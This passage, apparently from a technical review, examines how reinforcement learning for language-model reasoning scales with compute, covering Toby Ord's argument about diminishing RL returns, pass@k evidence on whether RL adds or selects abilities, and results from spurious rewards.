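This is a power law. If k were 0.1, for example, two successive tenfold increases in compute would cut an error rate of 50% to 40% and then to 32%. The constant is different for each model size, and so is k, which measures how efficiently the model learns:

k = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Here N is the number of parameters. A model of size N0 learns at half the maximum rate Kmax, one three times as large at 75%, and one nine times as large at 90%. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the improvement became small beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because each update took less compute and it could make more of them.

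Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to the models with up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the learning efficiency of the largest model quite accurately. They then repeated the experiment on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the formula again fitted well. This is reassuring because much RL research uses only Qwen. The largest Llama model reached a score of about 50%, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model.

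The team also tested whether RL needs a constant supply of new problems by keeping the total amount of training fixed and varying how often the model saw each problem. Repeating a set of problems 25 times did about as well as training once on a set 25 times as large. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit. In pre-training, repeated text loses much of its value after only a few epochs. Repetition probably works better in RL because the model writes new rollouts every time it sees a problem, so it isn't repeatedly learning to reproduce the same words.

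Repeating a narrow set of problems doesn't add variety, though. Tan and colleagues found steady improvement on other maths tests but very little on code or science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

Tan and colleagues' formula also has no ceiling below a perfect score, which seems to conflict with the S-curve. It has the same form as the power law that gave Khatri and colleagues a ceiling of 1.0. Both studies may still describe their own data correctly. Tan and colleagues say that their straight lines hold while performance is rising rapidly, and measurements from only that part of a curve may not show where it will flatten.

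### Why a straight line can hide a ceiling

Other studies in 2026 plotted the score against the logarithm of compute and fitted a straight line, or log-linear law:

R = Rref + b × log10(C/Cref)

Rref is the score at some reference amount of compute, Cref, and b is the gain per tenfold increase.

The middle of an S-curve resembles such a line because the curve hardly bends near its midpoint, where it stops getting steeper and starts to level off. The table below compares the S-curve from the worked example with a straight line and a second S-curve, whose ceiling is 0.8. All the numbers are invented.

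| Compute | S-curve with ceiling 0.6 | S-curve with ceiling 0.8 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Between 0.5 and 2 units of compute, the three columns differ by less than one percentage point, a gap that ordinary variation between RL runs could easily hide. At 100 units, they differ by up to 24 points. A researcher with data only from the first three rows couldn't tell whether the ceiling was 0.6 or 0.8, or whether there was one. The straight line would pass 100% before 1,000 units, but that doesn't show where the real curve bends.

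A fitted ceiling is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the run had begun to flatten. The ceiling of 0.645 for the long ScaleRL run is fairly secure, because the fit included 93% of the eventual gain. Ceilings from runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours are much less secure, because even on ScaleRL's own curve, a run of that length would have made only 65% to 70% of its gain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended two runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting, and one stayed closer to the straight line while the other flattened.

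Evidence from a commercial model has the same limitation. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) includes charts in which the model's score on its training problems rises log-linearly with the number of RL steps, and its accuracy on tasks outside the training data rises smoothly. This suggests that RL kept improving a much more capable model than those in the academic studies over the range shown. But the text doesn't give the slope or the amount of compute, and no outside group has checked the charts. Steps are also an imperfect measure of compute because longer rollouts use more compute, and Meta says that on some tests the model's reasoning became longer during training, then shorter, then longer again.

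Whether performance appears to level off can also depend on how it is measured. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that an Elo score rises log-linearly with training compute, and that the trend allows reliable forecasts across up to two orders of magnitude. In Elo, a rating system from chess, each 400-point advantage multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, and ratings have no upper limit. If a player's rating rises in a straight line, its chance of beating a fixed opponent follows an S-curve that levels off towards 100%.

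### How pre-training affects the returns

All of these runs began with a model that was already capable. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much this starting point matters in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They mostly used chess, because using ordinary language models would mean repeating expensive pre-training many times.

The researchers pre-trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games on the website Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained four sizes of model with GRPO on chess puzzles, starting from checkpoints (copies saved partway through a run) with different amounts of pre-training. The reward was 1 if every move in the solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

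Most of these runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues used the log-linear law. They found that pre-training affects both its intercept and its slope. Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and at the highest RL budget the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.99. Models that had trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

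GRPO compares a model's attempts at the same puzzle, which may explain the faster learning. A weak model fails every attempt at many puzzles, so it learns nothing from them. Better pre-training lets the model succeed on some attempts at some of these puzzles, which gives it a difference to learn from.

These results suggest that RL is a poor substitute for pre-training. Starting RL early, from a weak checkpoint, leaves more compute for RL but makes that compute less effective. When the total budget was small, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pre-training. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters, because further pre-training brought smaller gains. These shares apply to solving a puzzle in one attempt. When the models had 16 attempts per puzzle, RL helped less and extra pre-training was often the better use of compute.

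Other studies also suggest that the starting model matters. Khatri and colleagues found that Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, and Tan and colleagues found that larger models generally learned faster. But neither study varied pre-training alone. Scout, for instance, differs from the smaller model in design as well as size.

Chess is a much simpler setting than language, as the models used a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and every puzzle had a single correct solution. Shen and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on maths, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Again, checkpoints with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL, and those with more pre-training improved faster. All 14 checkpoints came from one run, so the loss fell as the number of tokens rose, and the experiment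 can't separate the effects of the two. The last checkpoint had also used only about a five-hundredth of Chinchilla's pre-training compute.

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model, so the best split between pre-training and RL compute at that scale is unknown. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. If anything like the shares from the chess experiments applied to models of that size, DeepSeek could have benefited from several times as much RL compute.

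## The argument that cheap gains from reinforcement learning are ending

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that developers had been getting cheap gains from RL, and that these would soon end. He published a slightly revised version in November as *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*.

Ord argues that a pass-or-fail reward carries very little information for the compute it takes to obtain, and OpenAI's charts show scores rising slowly as RL compute grows. This hardly mattered at first, because RL added only about 1% to the cost of training, so a tenfold increase in RL barely raised the total. But RL now uses nearly as much compute as pre-training, so further tenfold increases will multiply the total cost. Ord concludes that most future gains from RL will depend on inference compute, which developers pay for every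 time somebody uses the model.

### How much a reward can teach

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is much likelier. If a model solves a task with probability p, finding out whether an attempt succeeded provides on average

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a success rate of 50%, this is 0.5 + 0.5, or 1 bit, the most that a pass-or-fail reward can carry. At 1%, it is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, because a failure is no surprise. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, a success rate of 50% yields 0.0001 bits per token, and a success rate of 1% yields 0.000008.

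Pre-training provides far more information than reinforcement learning. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of the pre-training run. Chinchilla's loss of 1.92 is consistent with this, as it equals 2.8 bits when converted from natural logarithms. Reading 10,000 tokens of text therefore provides about 30,000 bits, compared with one bit at most from a rollout of the same length. Ord guesses that the hardest tasks for AI agents take a million tokens or more per attempt, which would make the gap a hundred times wider.

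Low success rates make this worse. In *Bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel compares RL with showing the model the right answer, which provides −log₂(p) bits, where p is the model's success rate. At a success rate of 1%, that is 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the reward provides. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same compute, as Patel assumes, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 would spend most of its training at success rates where rewards provide almost no information.

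But bits may be the wrong measure of learning. Ord himself points out that much of the text on the internet has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Much of that text is also unpredictable. Subtracting the floor of 1.69 from Chinchilla's loss leaves only about 0.33 bits per token that a better model could still learn to predict. Counting only those bits narrows the gap about eightfold, so RL would still provide thousands of times less information than pre-training.

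Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, therefore emphasises the relevance of what a model learns in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He argues that most of what a model learns in pre-training has nothing to do with any particular task, whereas every bit of an RL reward concerns success at the task itself. This would explain why RL can produce large gains in as few as ten updates. Millidge calls his account speculative, and one of his supporting points is weak. He notes that RL works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation provides feedback on every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the attempt succeeded.

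Experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, fit both views. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. For RL, LoRA worked as well as training the whole network, even when it added very few parameters. The researchers had expected this because rewards carry so little information. Ord therefore seems right that models learn few bits from RL, but those few can be enough for large gains on the tasks in training. He suspects the real drawback is that models improve less on everything else.

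A shortage of bits also doesn't explain why returns diminish. If RL simply needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for every gain, its curve would be just as steep on a logarithmic scale, only further to the right. The curve flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Longer rollouts could have this effect. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the updates. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of updates would rise half as much for each tenfold increase in compute as it would if rollout length stayed constant.

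### Exchange rates from OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME problems, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Each covered a range of about 100× on a logarithmic scale. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that a tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute.

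The figure of 10,000 is rounded up generously. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL compute, a 60-point rise would take about 4,300× as much. A later chart, from the launch of o3, shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. At that rate, a 60-point rise would take about 7,400× as much compute, which is closer to 10,000.

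If RL's slope is half that of inference, ten times the RL compute should improve scores about as much as three times the inference compute, because three is roughly the square root of ten. Ord checked this against finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reached the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks. But Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute and says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase, so this comparison can't confirm the pattern.

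To include pre-training, Ord uses two earlier studies, one of them on board games. Both estimated that 1,000 times the inference compute gives the same improvement as 100 times the training compute. The table shows three sizes of gain at these exchange rates. Each row lists three ways of getting the same gain.

| Pre-training compute | Inference compute | RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3× | 10× |
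| 20× | 100× | 10,000× |
| 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

The last row roughly matches the step from one GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4. Ord calls this conversion an educated guess, and small errors in the slopes change it enormously. If RL were as efficient as inference, the millionfold increase would become a thousandfold one.

Epoch AI questioned the figures in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), arguing that the o1 charts contain few data points and have no numbers on their compute axes, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. Ord's November version partly answers the objection about the axes because it includes a later copy of the charts with relative compute marked, but the absolute amounts are still unknown.

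Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms have probably made RL more efficient since o3. It cites a study in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with GRPO, though the study used far less compute than OpenAI did. If OpenAI's slope had also doubled, scaling RL would improve performance as quickly as scaling inference, and the 10,000× would shrink to 100×. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of training costs. Epoch gives good reason to distrust Ord's number, but it doesn't offer a better estimate because it has no training curve from a newer frontier model.

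The slope may also differ between models. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that returns to RL depended on how the base model interacted with the set of problems, as well as on total compute. Shen and colleagues found that more pre-training made the RL curve steeper in their chess models. The slope for o1 may therefore be a poor guide to the slope for a model with better pre-training and more varied tasks.

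The exchange rate doesn't apply to some tasks. Epoch agrees with Ord that adding inference compute is often more efficient when a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer. But it says that RL also lets a model solve tasks that the earlier model couldn't solve with any amount of inference, including many of those METR uses to test agents.

### Why the early gains were cheap

Suppose RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute and a developer keeps multiplying it by ten:

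| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain as using about three times as much inference compute. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds only 9% to total training compute. Once RL compute matches pre-training compute, getting the same gain again raises the total to 5.5 times its previous level.

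Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training costs had at most doubled. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about 500,000, which he rounds to a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. A million times as much compute would mean replacing each of those GPUs with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs, and using five years of the world's electricity.

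This arithmetic is sound, but RL's starting share of compute is uncertain. AI companies rarely publish their RL compute, and Ord relies on a widespread belief that o3's was still far below its pre-training compute.

The next tenfold increase in RL could still be worthwhile even when it requires a lot of compute. If a developer has used one unit of compute on pre-training and one on RL, ten times as much RL would take nine more units, once. By Ord's exchange rate, the developer could get the same gain by letting the model reason for about three times as long, which would add twice the current inference compute. RL would use less compute if inference at the current reasoning length came to more than 4.5 units over the model's lifetime, or a little over twice the training compute. This is plausible, because Ord says leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them.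 The calculation assumes that users want the improvement in all their requests. A further tenfold increase in RL would take another 90 units.

### How much developers spend on RL

The few disclosures suggest that RL's share of training compute has grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the two were about equal for that model. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were probably close.

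*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports a more extreme case. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, disclosed that it used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model. Digital Applied concludes that post-training (everything after pre-training, including RL) now takes more compute than pre-training at frontier labs in general. One coding model is weak evidence for a claim about frontier labs in general. The comparison also depends on the size of the base model, since a developer can exceed the pre-training compute of a small model with fairly little compute.

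Other reports describe priorities without giving shares. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that OpenAI concentrated on post-training for GPT-5 because it brought better marginal returns, but couldn't yet expand it to the scale of GPT-4.5. Ord's argument would predict this for a period when RL still took little compute. In January, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that labs were focusing intensely on RL compute and getting major gains from it.

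RL also takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOPs, because generating rollouts uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, each FLOP takes twice as long in RL as in pre-training. RL would then take up half the chip time with only a third of the FLOPs, so the period of cheap gains would end sooner if measured in money rather than FLOPs.

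A developer may have good reason to stop increasing RL compute before it exceeds pre-training compute. Ord suggested dividing compute between pre-training, RL and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2 in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which he posted with Toby Tremlett on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026. His exchange rates lead to the same ratio if gains rise with the logarithm of compute, because the best split is then proportional to the gain from each tenfold increase. A GPT-sized step takes two tenfold increases in pre-training, six in RL or three in inference, so one tenfold increase brings a half, a sixth or a third of a step, which is a ratio of 3:1:2.

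On this split, RL would take a quarter of training compute. Shen and colleagues found a similar share in small models, with the best share for RL rising from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. The match may be a coincidence, since the two estimates rest on such different evidence. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pre-training also gets the largest share, and the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls.

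By these estimates, an equal split like Grok 4's would give RL too much compute. But the estimates may not apply to a developer that is running out of good text, and Ord expects pre-training's share to decline for that reason. Whatever level RL's share settles at, RL compute can then grow only as fast as the whole training budget.

Revenue helps determine how fast that budget can grow. OpenAI has published graphs in which its compute and revenue both triple each year, and argues that more compute leads to better models, which bring in more revenue to pay for compute. Ord thinks it more likely that revenue growth determines how much compute the company can afford. He doubts that ten times the compute in one year would have brought in ten times the revenue.

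### The cost of longer reasoning

If RL becomes too expensive to scale up, developers can still use more inference compute. Ord had already found that most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, the model it was probably based on. With the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens, which the developer has to pay for on every request.

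Epoch AI agrees that much of the benefit of RL comes through longer outputs, but expects the extra cost to be temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, thanks to smaller models that imitate larger ones, more concise reasoning and better hardware.

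At that rate, falling prices would offset the added cost of tripling a model's reasoning in six to eight months. But Epoch acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them. Falling prices also mainly help people who want last year's abilities. A developer that needs three times as many tokens for the next improvement still has to pay for them at launch.

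### Progress since the prediction

Ord's forecast has become somewhat less pessimistic. In the October essay, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from another tenfold increase in RL. In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two", from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. By February, he thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then tenfold again. He expected a bit of a slowdown in 2026, but in the forum thread he predicted "appreciable slowing" mainly for 2027 and later. He also said scaling might become about half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020, and that a new kind of scaling could still take over.

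The slowdown hadn't appeared by September 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, was still rising by about 14 to 16 points a year. If the October essay meant that progress would stall within a year, this is evidence against it. The rise is compatible with the February forecast, though a steady rise through 2027 would be much harder to reconcile with it.

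The index can't show how much of the rise came from RL, since each new model may also have had more pre-training, better data, better algorithms and more inference compute. It also doesn't account for a lower cost per task. Ord expects measures like this to keep rising for a while as developers spend more on inference, even if RL brings smaller gains. He also notes that benchmarks are weighted towards the tasks developers have chosen for RL.

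A cleaner test would compare versions of the same base model trained with different amounts of RL, at equal reasoning lengths. Composer 1.5 nearly allows this comparison, because Digital Applied reports that Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on the same base model. By Ord's estimate, that should raise scores as much as using about 4.5 times the inference compute, so the new version should match the old one's scores with less than a quarter of the tokens.

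## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among existing ones

When a model solves more problems after RL, it may have learned new ways of reasoning, or it may just use its existing good ones more often. If RL only makes existing methods more likely, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and developers can raise that limit only through better pre-training or by teaching the model from some other source.

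### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. After RL, the model has a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@100 is only 50%. The base model has the higher pass rate when each model gets 35 or more attempts per problem. RL has made this model far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but has reduced the range of problems it can solve.

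When k is large, pass@k gives full credit for very rare successes. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the example, raising τ from 1% to 50% drops the base model's score from 100% to zero, while the trained model's score stays at 50%. A low threshold is more relevant to what RL could work with, because RL needs only an occasional success to reinforce.

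### Base models ahead at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters on maths, coding and image-based maths problems, before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

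On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. In a test on only two problems, they also found that the base model assigned high probabilities to the RL-trained model's responses, so it could easily have written them itself.

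Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. This makes sense if new methods have to come from outside the model.

Even if RL only selects among existing abilities, it still has much room to improve. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. They limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that new abilities might come from tasks with many rounds of interaction or from larger training runs than their own, which used only 2,000 maths problems.

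### Lucky guesses and newly solved problems

Part of the base models' lead may be due to luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Models don't guess at random, but they can still reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026) uses CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) leading to it are correct. Wen, Liu and Zheng argue that RL encourages correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, and report that it can extend the range of maths problems a model can solve.

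Luck probably doesn't explain the base models' whole lead, though. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on grade-school maths problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model on 23 of 25. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports manual checks in which most correct answers were supported by valid reasoning. The base models also led on code, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

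Pass@k can also fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Training only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This suggests that the losses come partly from too much training on problems the model can already solve, which developers could avoid.

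### Tasks the base model almost never solves

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a model with RL for longer than usual and reported that it could solve a wider range of problems. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), they showed this on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, which the base model did poorly on. In Yue and colleagues' run on ordinary maths, longer training instead narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Training length therefore can't be the only factor, and the base model's starting ability on the task also seems to matter.

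*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a more striking result on a family of programming puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After several stages of RL on 742 other puzzles from the same family, it solved all 100. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts means the original success rate was very probably below 0.03%. The model may still have written programs that passed some of a puzzle's tests, which RL could have reinforced if it rewarded partial success.

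Some researchers still call this selection. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises an argument that RL never introduces tokens outside the base model's distribution, so it can only sharpen the choice among tokens the model could already produce. But a language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, so in that sense the base model can already produce every solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution too.

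Improvements at each step also compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. RL has only made the model more likely to take steps it could already take, but in testing it would appear to have gained an ability.

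Whether RL adds abilities therefore depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* concludes that RL mostly improves selection among possible answers on tasks the base model already solves, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of what that model can do.

### The same training on two models

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tried to reconcile these results. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 maths problems. Each of the 200 updates used 512 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. They also trained a second copy of the Qwen model on the maths problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions, so the two starting models differ in more than their family.

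The table shows scores before and after RL that used only maths problems. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science exam, and in BoxNet the model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets.

| Benchmark | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
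| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Pass@1024 fell in five of the six maths comparisons, as Yue and colleagues would predict, and rose on BoxNet, where both models started with low scores. The GPQA figures mean little at 1,024 attempts because each question has only four options, so random guessing would almost certainly find the right answer at least once.

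The AIME results are also weak evidence. Each test has 30 problems, and Qwen's pass@1024 changed by only two problems each year. The base model had solved the two problems lost in 2024 in only three and one of its 1,024 attempts, respectively. Cheng and colleagues calculate that changes of this size could easily arise by chance.

The BoxNet gains are larger, but a few problems can account for much of them. On one problem, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749, out of a total gain of 1,011 successes across the 14 newly solved problems. It lost 2,819 successes on the 16 problems it could already solve, so its average accuracy fell even though it solved more problems overall.

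RL can also eliminate a method that the base model used often. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training raised its pass@1 on CodeContests to 31.6%, but lowered its pass@1024 to 60.5%. One problem was to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After training, every program the model wrote for this problem was too slow. On another problem, training raised the model's number of successes from zero to 74.

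### Fewer strategies, some of them unseen

To find out how the reasoning had changed, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses from the base Qwen model and 16 from the maths-trained one on each of 240 questions. One language model described the strategy in each response and grouped responses that used the same strategy, and a second checked the labels. For example, searching through every case and simplifying a formula would count as different strategies, but responses that differed only in notation would count as using the same one.

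After RL, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one coding question about finding patterns close together in a text, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the search range.

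The base model may already have been able to use these strategies. If it used a strategy in 5% of its responses, a batch of 16 would contain no example of it 44% of the time. A second batch of 16 responses from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first. The 12.7% is therefore an upper limit on how often the trained model used a new strategy in this sample, and the true figure could be far lower.

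Outside maths, the same training moved the two models' scores in opposite directions on eight of 14 benchmarks. On ACPBench, a test of planning, Qwen's score rose from 54.3% to 66.1%, while Gemma's fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a test of using software tools, Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Some of these changes may have little to do with reasoning. In one tool-use example, the trained Qwen model made the correct request but then repeated it, so the response counted as wrong.

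### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a simple mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. The chance of solving a problem is the sum, over the strategies that can work, of

chance of choosing the strategy × chance of carrying it out correctly

RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely. This increase carries over from a training problem to a new one in proportion to how similar the model's internal representations of the two are. With enough training, only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems remain, and their probabilities keep the same ratios to each other as in the base model.

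Suppose a base model has three strategies, A, B and C, for a new problem, and training favours B and C equally over A. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the model carries out each strategy perfectly.

| Strategy | Chance before RL | Chance after RL | Pass@100 if only this strategy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 100% → 0% |
| B | 39% | 97.5% | 100% → 100% |
| C | 1% | 2.5% | 63% → 92% |

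The same training could therefore raise or lower pass@100, depending on which strategy the new problem requires. It could also affect two models differently if they tended to use different strategies before training. These effects don't require a new strategy, so a rise in pass@1024 like the one on BoxNet doesn't prove that RL has created one.

The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start, so it doesn't show that RL can't create new ones. It also assumes that training leaves the model's internal representations unchanged, and that the representations of different training problems don't overlap. To predict scores on a new problem, it assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on that problem. Real training changes the whole network, so these assumptions can hold only approximately. Without measurements of how similar the model's representations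 of the problems are, the theory can fit almost any mix of gains and losses after the fact.

Cheng and colleagues also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 maths solutions from a larger Qwen model. In the theory, RL strengthens every strategy that works, while fine-tuning strengthens only those in its examples. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME from 14.3% to 63.0%, while RL raised it to 33.1%. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a stronger teacher can add abilities. But after fine-tuning, Qwen did worse on ten of the 14 benchmarks outside maths, and Gemma did worse on all 14.

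### Improvement from meaningless rewards

The clearest evidence that RL can bring out existing abilities comes from rewards that contain no information about the right answer. The random-reward result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, who also trained the model with other rewards. The table shows the gains on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
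|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a random half of responses) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

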